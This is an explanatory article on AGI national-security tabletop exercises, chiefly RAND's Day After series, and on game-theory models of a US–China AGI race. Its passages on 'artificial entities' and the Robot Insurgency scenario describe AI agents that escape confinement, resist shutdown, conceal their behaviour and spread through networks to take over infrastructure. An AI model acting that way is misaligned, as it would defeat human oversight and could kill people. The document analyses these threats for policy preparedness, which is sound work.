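# AGI wargames and national security scenario exercises as ways of explaining frontier AI risk

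## What are these exercises, and why are they used to explain AI risk?

An AGI wargame is a simulated crisis about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which officials, analysts or company staff play the people who would have to decide what to do. Since 2024 several policy institutes have run such exercises, mostly for people who work on national security, and have published what the players said. Much of the published record comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation that has long worked for the US military. Exercises have also been run in other countries. *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise held in spring 2025 by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office.

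Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but the definition is not settled. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. One defines AGI as AI that can do every intellectual task a person can do, at human level or better. The other defines it by the capacity to climb quickly to superhuman capability. RAND's own publications vary. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd) refers to human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks, while *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. A system could pass the economic test by doing most office work and still fail the "every intellectual task"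 test. An official who hears a company announce AGI therefore has to ask which test the company applied, and several scenarios depend on that question.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' or operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. In RAND's scenarios, a "rogue AI agent" is a system that acts without direction from any person or government. Misuse is a separate problem in which a person or state directs the AI, so the familiar tools of policing, deterrence and war can still be used against whoever is directing it.

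### Why most "AGI wargames" are tabletop exercises

Most of these events are closer to tabletop exercises than to wargames. In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, and there are usually opposing sides and someone who rules on outcomes. In a tabletop exercise, participants take roles and talk through a scripted crisis with a facilitator, and the scripted events stay the same whatever they decide.

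The economist Thomas Schelling defined games narrowly in a 1964 exchange that RAND later reprinted. He argued that a game needs "at least two separate decision centers", neither of which knows what the other is planning. Players can misread one another, bluff, bargain or threaten only under these conditions. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a post on a policy-gaming blog, notes that RAND's Day After format has no strategic interaction of this kind, because all the participants respond to the scenario as one group. RAND uses both terms. Smith and colleagues call their sessions tabletop exercises and mention in a footnote that they have also been called games.

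The difference limits what anyone can learn from a session. If the group recommends that Washington ask Beijing for help, there is no Chinese team to accept or refuse. If it recommends cutting a rogue AI off from the network, nobody plays the AI and tries to get around the block. Some longer games have opposing teams, but most of the evidence about officials comes from the short one-group format.

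### How a Day After session works

A Day After AGI exercise lasts two hours, involves 10 to 16 people and requires no preparation. RAND kept it light so that the same scenario could be used with many different groups. In most of the published runs, the group plays the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor who has called the meeting. Each participant takes a post and speaks for its interests and responsibilities, without having to imitate anyone who has held it. In some other sessions, participants draw on their own experience instead.

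In the first turn, a subject-matter expert briefs the participants on an unfolding crisis, using intelligence reports and public information, and takes their questions. The facilitator then leads them through a discussion of policy objectives, options and likely consequences, and they make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it just takes an unexpected direction, and the group goes through the same steps again. For example, the Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a deadly cyberattack by an unknown attacker. Its second turn, set a week later, brings confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. At the end, the facilitator asks the participants to judge their first response given what they now know. Some runs add a stage called "backcasting", in which the group considers what somebody could have done beforehand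 to prevent or soften the crisis.

The designers set each crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tell participants to assume that politics, diplomacy and technical vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today. William Jones, who worked on games at RAND for decades, argued for this approach in the same 1964 exchange, saying that games should start from current newspapers and add only future equipment. This keeps the briefing short and the setting believable. But it also means that AI advances while the government's own tools do not, which may make the government look more helpless than it would be.

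Participants' fictional staffs also give them a list of possible courses of action. In a 1973 RAND paper on scenario design, which the gaming blog summarises, Peter deLeon warned that a designer can unintentionally make some options more attractive than others, and that a team given a list has less reason to come up with its own. When two groups choose the same response, the list may therefore explain part of their agreement.

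A dedicated notetaker records the discussion under three headings. "Key issues" are the judgments the group's recommendations depended on, such as who launched an attack. "Capabilities" are things participants wished the government had, and "playbooks" are plans they wished somebody had already written. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and publish an after-action report. The notetakers record both what participants ask for and what the conversation implies they would need, so each published list mixes participants' words with RAND's inferences.

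Not all participants are officials. Smith and colleagues' attendance table for their four Robot Insurgency runs adds up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff, 11 of them in a single session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. RAND first looked for officials whose agencies already dealt with AI policy, then added officials from agencies that AGI might affect, people recommended by invitees and RAND's own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. This is a sensible way to find participants with something to say, but it also favours people who take AI more seriously than the average department does.

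### Where the format comes from

Smith and colleagues say their exercises drew on RAND's earlier Day After methodology, and they refer readers to chapter 12 of the 2003 RAND volume *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking*. The methodology dates back to at least 1993, when Millot, Molander and Wilson reported to the US Air Force, in *"The Day After..." Study*, on four series of exercises about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The scenarios dealt with a Soviet arsenal no longer under central control, a nuclear-armed opponent in the Middle East, a nuclear attack on a US ally in Korea, and a nuclear conflict in South Asia. A total of 239 people took part in at least one series.

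Teams of six to 12 acted as the president's advisers and wrote a decision memo at each of three steps. "The Day Of" was set at a critical change in the nuclear status quo. "The Day After" followed the use of a nuclear weapon. In the last step, "The Day Before", the teams went back months or years and asked which policies might have made the crisis less likely or less damaging.

Millot and colleagues explained why they chose this method. A literature review would have captured only the views of the few people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. They had no way to draw a random sample for a questionnaire, and percentages would have suggested more precision than they could claim. They also considered two-sided games, with one team playing the United States and another playing a new nuclear power. They rejected these because each game might run differently, which would make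 the participants' strategies hard to compare, and because running the games would leave the researchers too busy to observe. RAND's exercises therefore lacked an opponent who responds, the feature Schelling would have missed most.

They also said their findings carried no statistical weight, and presented them as a summary of the main schools of thought likely to dominate the debate in Washington. The AGI reports should be read the same way, since RAND again picks its participants deliberately. Readers can learn from them which arguments experienced people use under pressure, but very little about how many people in government would make each argument.

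Two years later RAND extended the method from nuclear weapons to computers. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995 for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, with more than 170 participants from government, industry, the military and research. In the scenario, set around 2000, Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and attacks the information systems of the United States and its allies. The exercise is the closest predecessor of the AGI series because it also involved a new technology that few senior officials understood, a danger with almost no track record, and attacks that might leave nobody sure who was responsible.

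In 1993 and 1995, "The Day Before" was a standard part of the exercise, and *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* identifies it as the step that distinguishes the format from other crisis exercises. Only some runs in the AGI series include it. Leaving it out makes the exercise less useful for getting officials to think about loss of control because, as participants in the Robot Insurgency runs said, there are few good options once an AI system has spread through the world's networks.

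### Why rehearse a technology that may not exist yet

RAND's case for gaming AGI rests on the prediction that Washington will probably make policy on it mainly in response to crises and particular incidents, rather than in advance. Smith and colleagues argue that this is likely because AGI's effects could be so large and the form they will take is so uncertain. If so, the useful task now is to work out what a government would want to have ready when such a crisis arrives. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* makes the more general point that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins. The argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Mitre and Predd expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether or not a company reaches AGI soon, and RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* calls on national security leaders to be ready to adapt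 their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology.

One objection is that these exercises rehearse responding to a crisis, while some AI dangers may allow no second attempt and so have to be prevented. RAND's partial answer is that the lists from each session are meant for use now. If every group wants a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles, and no participant knows of one, somebody can start building it before any attack. This answer works well for resilience and emergency planning, but less well for the safety of the AI systems themselves. Their safety depends on how companies train and test them, which a cabinet-level meeting during an emergency has little reason to discuss.

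Another reason to use these exercises is that gaming, according to Smith and colleagues, suits problems whose structure is still unclear, where analysts do not yet know which factors matter or how they connect. When experienced people have to agree on a recommendation, they quickly reveal what they are unsure about, and a good notetaker can record it. A session can therefore provide evidence about what officials would worry about, ask for and recommend. But the scenario writers decide how the AI behaves, so a session provides no evidence about whether an AI system would act that way.

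### How large the series is and who pays for it

Rich Girven of RAND wrote in October 2025 that his team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios over the past year, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 or 14 players per run. As of August 2026, RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* gave the total only as "hundreds" of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners.

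The published findings on any one scenario rest on far fewer sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), the first report in the series, draws on six runs, and the Robot Insurgency report draws on four. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs with 119 participants. The Robot Insurgency team also made small changes to the story and the response options as it went along, to sharpen the discussion, so its runs were not identical. RAND plans to judge which policies are best only after comparing larger numbers of runs.

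The exercises of the 1990s were done for the Air Force and then the Office of the Secretary of Defense, but the AGI series has no government client. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre initiates its own work and pays for it from RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts. Smith and colleagues name the donors behind their report: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Several of them also fund research on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors and grantors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and nothing in the published reports contradicts that. But the assurance covers only findings and recommendations, and funding can matter earlier, when an institution decides which dangers deserve a research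 centre.

### Research, training and persuasion

Organisers tend to describe these exercises as serving several purposes, including research and training. Smith and colleagues used theirs for research, to learn which issues participants tried to make sense of, which capabilities they wanted and which playbooks they found missing. RAND says that the games help people refine their decision-making in a crisis, and Girven, who gives the goal as preparedness and not prediction, presents the platform as a way to rehearse one. Research and training conflict when designers improve a scenario between runs, as they often do, because the changes suit training but make it harder to compare groups for research.

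Persuasion is the purpose that organisers mention least. RAND does not list it among the aims of the AGI series, but one stated purpose of the 1995 exercise, to sharpen senior executives' focus on information warfare, came close to it. The designers also judged candidate scenarios partly as teaching tools. Molander and colleagues thought the method especially useful for a subject so new and technical that the people who usually hold policy posts needed a quick basic education in it. The same is true of AI today, which largely explains why policy centres use simulated crises to explain AI risk. Ministers and generals are more willing to spend two hours on a simulated emergency than on reading machine learning papers.

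Robert Levine, the critic in the 1964 exchange, warned that people who have worked through a scenario may come to think it probable when its designers claimed only that it was plausible, and that dangers no game covers then get less attention than they should. Something similar happened in the 1995 exercise, where participants almost always came to see the threat as more serious. The designers took this as a sign that the problem was hard, and reported that their own views had changed in the same way. They also admitted that they had packed the most severe cyber threats they could find into one short period. Nobody can say how much of the shift came from learning and how much from this concentration of threats, because no comparison group played a milder scenario.

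## How do the papers behind the exercises define the AGI problem?

RAND's analysts have published their view of which dangers deserve a scenario. Mitre and Predd date the organisation's AGI initiative to December 2023 and say it exists to address how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI. Their February 2025 paper, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, sets out a list that several later RAND papers build on. A month later Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, presented the list to a Senate subcommittee.

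The initiative's question narrows the subject by treating AGI as an event to which Washington responds. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* opens similarly, with presidents whose plans were disrupted by events they had not chosen: the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The comparison is only partly apt because those shocks came from abroad. Several leading AI companies are American, and the US government could regulate or inspect them long before any crisis.

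### The five problems

The first problem on the list is "wonder weapons". The danger is that one state gets there first and gains a sudden military advantage that nobody else can offset. In written testimony that shares the paper's title, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave senators the example of a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could attack first and leave the enemy unable to retaliate. He called this a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting a Cold War phrase for a nuclear attack that destroys the other side's weapons before it can use them. He thought such an advantage could upset the military balance in important regions, encourage proliferation and speed up the technological race. In June 2025 he gave a talk to SMA, a Pentagon-sponsored programme that hosts outside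 speakers. SMA's summary of the talk, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), adds a second candidate, a tool that accurately predicts how complex situations will turn out, and notes that no wonder weapon existed at the time.

"Systemic shifts" also concern states, but here the advantage goes to the country that makes the best use of AGI. Mitre cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it. Large-scale military use of AGI could change which ways of fighting work. If AI made sensors much better at finding submarines, for example, a navy that depends on hiding them would lose much of its strength. The harm falls on countries that adapt slowly, and it may build up without any single attack.

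These two problems imply different policies. If a wonder weapon is coming, a lead of a few months might be decisive, which is a reason to hurry. If adoption matters more than invention, a country can tolerate coming second and has less reason to skimp on safety testing. Mitre told the senators that either might happen and did not say which he thought more likely.

The "empowered nonexperts" problem involves a person or small group who wants to cause serious harm but lacks the skill. AGI would act as a "malicious mentor", explaining the steps towards a dangerous weapon and putting them in context. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but he argues that advances in related fields are making the practical work easier and that AI agents might do some of the tasks themselves. This is misuse rather than loss of control, since the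 AI does what its user asks.

The AI itself becomes the threatening actor only in the fourth problem, "artificial entities". Mitre imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes its confined environment and acts across the internet on its own. It might be misaligned, behaving in ways its designers or operators did not intend, and so cause harm that nobody wanted. In the extreme case, pursuing its objectives gives it an incentive to resist being turned off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. A great many tasks therefore give a system some reason to stay on. Whether a real system would act on that reason depends on how its developers trained it and what other considerations affect its behavior, neither of which is covered in the testimony.

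The last problem, "instability", doesn't require AGI to exist. As nations and companies race towards it, a government may act on what it believes a rival is about to achieve, so a false rumour of a breakthrough could be as dangerous as a real breakthrough. Mitre warns that a misreading could lead to an arms build-up or a pre-emptive attack, as strategists feared during the Cold War. The threatening actors are again mostly states, and fear and miscalculation cause the harm.

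### How much of the argument is about losing control

Three of the five problems are mainly about competition between states, one is about malicious people, and one is about the AI itself. Mitre uses the phrase "loss-of-control" once in his written testimony, in the last of five sentences on artificial entities. There he cites testimony that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, gave to a different Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

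The passage is short and leaves out most of what an official would need in order to understand the danger. It describes an AI that has already escaped and has the wrong aims, but it does not explain how an AI could acquire such aims in training, how its operators might fail to notice, or why they might struggle to shut it down once they did. Mitre also presents loss of control as the extreme case, in which an AI has become "an independent actor on the global stage". But operators could lose control of a system well before that point, while it was still far too limited to concern diplomats.

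The testimony also omits a connection between the fourth problem and the fifth. A race can make loss of control more likely because it gives countries and companies a reason to cut back on safety work. The testimony links racing to tension, arms build-ups and war, but not to badly tested AI, a link that RAND's later game theory does include.

The audience partly explains this. On 25 March 2025 Mitre was addressing the Cybersecurity Subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the military. He opened by asking its members what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced that its next model could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones. The question suited them because it made AGI a matter of cyber offence and defence, which they already knew about. He closed by proposing the five problems as a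 way to evaluate the next National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document. That would at least oblige defence planners to say something about AI systems acting on their own, but a defence strategy has limited influence over the companies that train the leading models.

RAND also published a video in which Mitre goes through the list more briefly. He covers the fourth problem in two sentences and leaves out misalignment and resistance to shutdown. He returns to loss of control at the end, when he asks the government to do three things. First, it should understand the current state of the technology, which is hard because government isn't developing it. Second, it should look for national security uses, including possible paths to a wonder weapon, and give operators the computing power and networks to experiment. Third, it should prepare for contingencies. His first example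 is loss of control, and his second is a technological surprise that puts China ahead.

The second of these requests could easily worsen the problems on the list. If Washington looks for a wonder weapon, Beijing has more reason to expect one, and that expectation drives the instability Mitre fears. He was aware of this difficulty and, according to SMA's summary of his June talk, stressed that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. The third request comes closest to the purpose of the Day After exercises. It also treats both a machine that nobody can stop and a Chinese lead as surprises for which a prudent government has a plan ready.

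### AI accidents as a shared danger

RAND's next papers gave more attention to how AI accidents would affect relations between states. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, imagines eight futures, three of which are described in a 2025 summary on geopolitic.ro. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals, especially China, gain. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States comes out ahead of others. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

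The third of these futures depends on the AI's own behaviour, which is unusual in a study of national power. It is also rather hopeful, because people notice the malfunction, survive it, identify AI as the cause and still have the authority to stop. An AI system that concealed its behaviour or resisted correction might prevent one or more of those steps. The Corked Bottle is therefore more useful for understanding how an accident could change policy than for understanding what happens if the accident can't be contained.

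In August 2025 two RAND researchers, Michael Chase and William Marcellino, revisited the five problems to ask where the United States and China would fight, compete or cooperate. In the paper's opening, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND* entry, they accept that AGI will probably raise tensions between the two countries but argue that neither can manage certain dangers alone, such as rogue actors with new weapons of mass destruction and autonomous agents that set off a crisis. On this view, the danger of uncontrolled AI gives the rivals a reason to talk, as the danger of accidental nuclear war once did.

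Chase and Marcellino do not expect this shared interest to be enough. RAND says in its newsletter that cooperation will take deliberate diplomacy. According to Longterm Wiki, their suggestions include expert working groups, gradual confidence-building measures and "Track 1.5" dialogues, in which officials and outside experts meet informally. These modest steps suit a relationship in which each side suspects the other of using safety talks to slow it down. They would help two governments avoid mistaking a rogue AI's attack for each other's, but they would do much less to prevent the rogue AI, since that depends on what happens inside companies that may not take part in the talks.

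### The race as a game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the problem mathematically. A simpler game, with payoffs invented for illustration, shows the model's logic.

Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. A country whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and a country whose rival races gets 2 by racing instead of 1. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950.

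If racing also risks a catastrophe that would hurt both countries equally, each side's payoff might fall by 1.5 when one country races and by 2 when both do.

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Rival holds back, after catastrophe cost | Rival races, after catastrophe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |

You now do better by holding back if your rival does too (3 beats 2.5), but you still do better by racing if your rival races (0 beats −0.5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual restraint no longer requires either country to give up a higher payoff, but each must be confident that the other will hold back.

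Abraham and colleagues give each country the same sort of choice, between a "baseline" strategy that develops AGI with normal attention to risk and an "accelerated" one that goes faster by giving risk reduction a lower priority. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B, which is normally smaller. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives.

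If both are cautious, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. The second figure is larger, so breaking away pays, when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left-hand side is the increase in a country's chance of coming first if it races alone, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when this product exceeds c and in a coordination game when it is less than c. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which are again invented numbers, the product is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the catastrophe cost is 1, both countries race and get 5 each. If it is 3, they can settle on restraint and get 6 each, but they may also get stuck racing and get 3 each.

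In the formula, the tension between Mitre and Predd's first two problems is about the size of A − B. A wonder weapon would make that gap enormous, and racing would be hard to resist. If adoption matters more than invention, the gap is small and even a moderate danger makes restraint stable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the claim about wonder weapons. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also be extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy. A large A − B would then come with a large c. They conclude that states which put survival first face a trust dilemma, where cooperation is the better choice if each can rely on the other. In RAND's terms, that is the coordination game. The disagreement is mostly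 about how big the danger is, which the formula can't determine.

### What RAND's model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". It is neutral about the size of the danger, but some of its assumptions may make racing look better than it is.

One assumption is that c stays the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A cautious country therefore suffers the full loss if its rival accelerates, and can't reduce it by holding back. Accelerating remains the best reply to a rival that accelerates, however large c is, even if it stands for human extinction. In the invented game, if a second racer raised c from 1.5 to 3, racing against a racer would bring −1 and holding back would bring −0.5. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous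 than one, and leave that case for future work.

The model also subtracts c from both countries' payoffs when the cautious one gets to AGI first, as long as the other was accelerating. This fits the risk of war, which a race might raise whoever wins. It doesn't fit loss of control so well, because AGI built at the baseline pace is described as less risky. Suppose instead that c were subtracted only when the accelerating country won. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, a country facing an accelerating rival would do better to stay cautious once c exceeded 8. It would give up some chance of finishing first for some chance that the first AGI is safe. The assumption about when c applies therefore matters a great deal to an official deciding whether caution makes sense when China is racing.

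A country that accelerates, wins the race and loses control of its AGI still receives the prize, A, minus the cost. But most of what A stands for, such as military advantage and strategic leverage, requires a system that does what its owners want. Abraham and colleagues mention that rewards and costs might depend on each other, but they treat this as another possible extension, although it is close to the centre of the loss-of-control problem.

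All this follows partly from how much c includes. It covers misuse by nonexperts, uncontrolled AGI and instability between great powers, so three of the five hard problems share one number. That keeps the algebra manageable but hides the fact that the dangers have different remedies. A hotline between capitals, for example, might lower the risk of war without helping a company that can't tell whether its model is deceiving it.

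RAND's dilemma comes from the shared danger of catastrophe, which is the only thing that makes mutual racing worse than mutual restraint in its model. If c is zero, the two outcomes have the same payoff. In the invented game, mutual racing is wasteful even without the risk of catastrophe, because each side gets 2 instead of 3.

The AI is not a player in either game. It has no moves or payoffs and doesn't respond to what the countries do. Abraham and colleagues list private firms and additional states as players a fuller model might include, but not the AI. They also assume that governments guide what firms do, which is in tension with Mitre's point that government isn't developing the technology. The game ends when AGI arrives, which is reasonable for a study of racing, but the hardest part of keeping control of an AGI would begin at about that moment.

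### Racing over several rounds

In a longer version of the game the countries choose again and again. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and both then collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. Each gets C if both are cautious and D if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets F. If each country fixes its strategy for good at the start, mutual caution is stable when

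((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

When AGI is far off, p is close to 1 and the left-hand side shrinks towards zero. The final prize then matters little, and countries stay cautious as long as caution earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone would. This condition is hard to meet because a country that moves faster may well sell better products and attract more investment. As AGI gets closer, p falls and the final prize matters more. In this model, an agreement is easiest to keep when AGI still seems distant, which is also when governments see the least need for one.

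Conditional promises make cooperation easier. Suppose both countries agree to be cautious, and each will accelerate permanently if the other ever cheats. If AGI is distant enough, cooperation can then last as long as C exceeds D, meaning that mutual caution leaves both countries better off before AGI arrives than mutual racing does. But the threat deters a country only if the other side would notice the cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasize verification, and the need for both governments to share an assessment of the danger and know that they share it.

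Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries perceive the same risks. If simulated crises persuaded Washington that c is large while Beijing still believed it was small, Beijing would accelerate whatever Washington did, and Washington's best reply would still be to accelerate. An exercise that persuaded only one government would therefore change neither country's choice, unless something also changed the other government's mind or let the first do more than choose a speed.

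RAND has since extended this line of work. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games and eventually adds cumulative existential and systemic risks, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. He finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Here too, misalignment is one of several dangers that change the players' payoffs.

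### Strategies for getting through the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. They want it to keep as many long-term options open as it can, whatever course the technology takes. This means making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries whose AI-enabled forces are changing quickly.

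This strategy is attractive because a government can strengthen its defences without knowing when AGI will arrive or who will build it. Like the exercises, though, it offers little help against a danger that must be handled correctly the first time.

In RAND's own game model, resilience can leave both countries worse off, because it lowers c, the damage a catastrophe would do, and so can remove their reason to hold back. With the numbers used above, damage of 3 allows the two countries to settle on mutual restraint, worth 6 each. If better defences cut the damage to 1, racing becomes each country's best choice again and both end up with 5. If they were racing anyway, the same defences raise each side's payoff from 3 to 5 and are worth having. Whether resilience helps therefore depends on whether restraint was ever realistic, and Frelinger and Mueller's approach makes most sense to somebody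 who thinks it wasn't.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience and risk management core elements of a competitive national strategy. He compares a country to an athlete who has to last through several events, so a country that neglects accidents and failures is competing badly. This is a shrewd way to recommend safety to officials who think mainly about rivals, but it gives them little reason to adopt safety measures that would slow their country down without making it more competitive.

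*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shifts most clearly towards the concerns of the fourth problem. It names two interdependent prerequisites for humanity to benefit from AI: an environment in which people and AI coexist and people keep meaningful agency, and a global security architecture that keeps competitors stable enough to build that environment. Just over a year earlier, Predd and Mitre had put artificial entities fourth in a list of five, whereas in the 2026 paper, whether people keep their agency is half of the framework. Meaningful agency is broader than control over a particular AI system, because people could lose it gradually by handing over decisions to machines that always follow instructions.

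Analysts outside RAND have often kept the focus on US–China rivalry. CNAS (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the competition into four successive phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one possesses it, and both possess it. The paper warns that the race could lead to a disastrous accident as well as war, and it tells policymakers to manage the tension between rivalry and coordination without expecting to resolve it. But describing a state as "possessing" AGI assumes that the state controls it, so the four phases leave out an AGI that nobody controls.

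CNAS also raises a difficulty for RAND's model. If AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable, the phases may blur together and policymakers would have to calculate differently. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. A government that can't tell whether that event has happened can't easily check that a rival is keeping a promise to hold back. It also wouldn't know when to stop planning for a race and start asking whether the system it already has is under control.

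## What do officials do when the attacker turns out to be an AI?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, AI agents are already out of control when the meeting begins, but nobody at the table knows it. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario four times over two months from spring 2025 and published the results on 22 October that year. They designed it to cover both a large cyberattack by a state using AI agents and an attack by agents that nobody directs. The two are hard to tell apart at first, because a rogue agent would have to start by acting through computer networks, just as a hostile government would. The designers leaned towards the rogue agents. They concede that it is unclear what form a loss of control would take, but justify the choice by how large the harm might be.

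### Two meetings, a week apart

The scenario is set in late 2025 or early 2026. Somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones and robots, along with the computers that run water and power systems. RAND calls these cyber-physical systems. Their software controls physical equipment, so an attack on the software can kill people. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles. Disruptions are occurring across the United States, and a fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks worldwide.

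The participants, playing the president's cabinet-level security advisers, have to respond without knowing who the attacker is. They can consider military action against states that seem to be implicated, or a shutdown of digital systems. A rogue AI is already one of the suspects, so when the second turn reveals that an AI was responsible, it is not much of a surprise.

A week later in the story, the group meets again and learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and started to take over factories. They are damaging economies and armed forces. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate with the participants.

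Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, later described the kind of AI that could threaten people's survival in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). It would be integrated with important systems, and so able to affect the physical world as well as computer networks. It could keep running without human maintainers, and its goals would lead it to threaten people on a large scale. An AI confined to data centres still needs people to supply electricity and replace broken hardware, which gives them some power over it that they might lose if it controlled robots and factories. A separate RAND paper, on AGI in robot bodies, treats the spread of such machines as a national security risk in itself, though it expects the benefits of advanced robots to outweigh the risks in many settings.

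The deaths in Los Angeles also give a cabinet-level group an obvious reason to meet, but participants therefore encounter loss of control only in a deadly form. Vermeer notes that rogue AI incidents could take many forms and vary widely in severity. An agent that copied itself to a server without permission and then did nothing harmful would also be out of its operators' control, but officials would find it harder to decide whether to treat that as an emergency.

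### Who took part

The balance of officials and analysts varied widely among the four groups, which had 17 officials and 33 analysts in total. The first two groups together had four principals (people who had held top posts), one government staff member and 22 analysts. The third had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth had three principals, eight government staff and no analysts.

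Smith and colleagues write that two groups included current or former senior principals playing posts they knew firsthand, but their attendance table lists principals in three groups. This may be because the only principal in the first run played an unfamiliar post.

The current officials came from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the intelligence agencies. Some of the former officials had been deputy secretaries. RAND's outside analysts came from universities and think tanks, and the attendance table has no category for people from AI companies.

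The report is most useful where it gives the number of runs in which a subject came up.

| What participants raised | Runs |
|---|---|
| Who was behind the attack | All four |
| Whether more attacks were coming | All four |
| How to shut down vulnerable machines | All four |
| Cooperation with China against the rogue agents | All four |
| Ways to counterattack the agents | All four |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | All four |
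| AI for cyberdefence | All four, though only some participants |
| How the public would react | Two |
| Civil rights and security problems with shutdown switches | Two |
| Communications the agents could not have compromised | One |

Both the group of officials and the group of mostly junior analysts raised the concerns that came up in all four runs, so those concerns are less likely to reflect the habits of one profession. They could still come from the script, which was nearly the same each time. Smith and colleagues report what participants worried about and asked for, but not each group's final recommendation to the president.

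### Why the identity of the attacker mattered so much

Participants considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted a forceful response to keep Beijing from making a move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, Washington would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

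Participants thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly mobilise forces around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security. It also could not hedge by doing a little of both, since even a small mobilisation might spoil the request for help.

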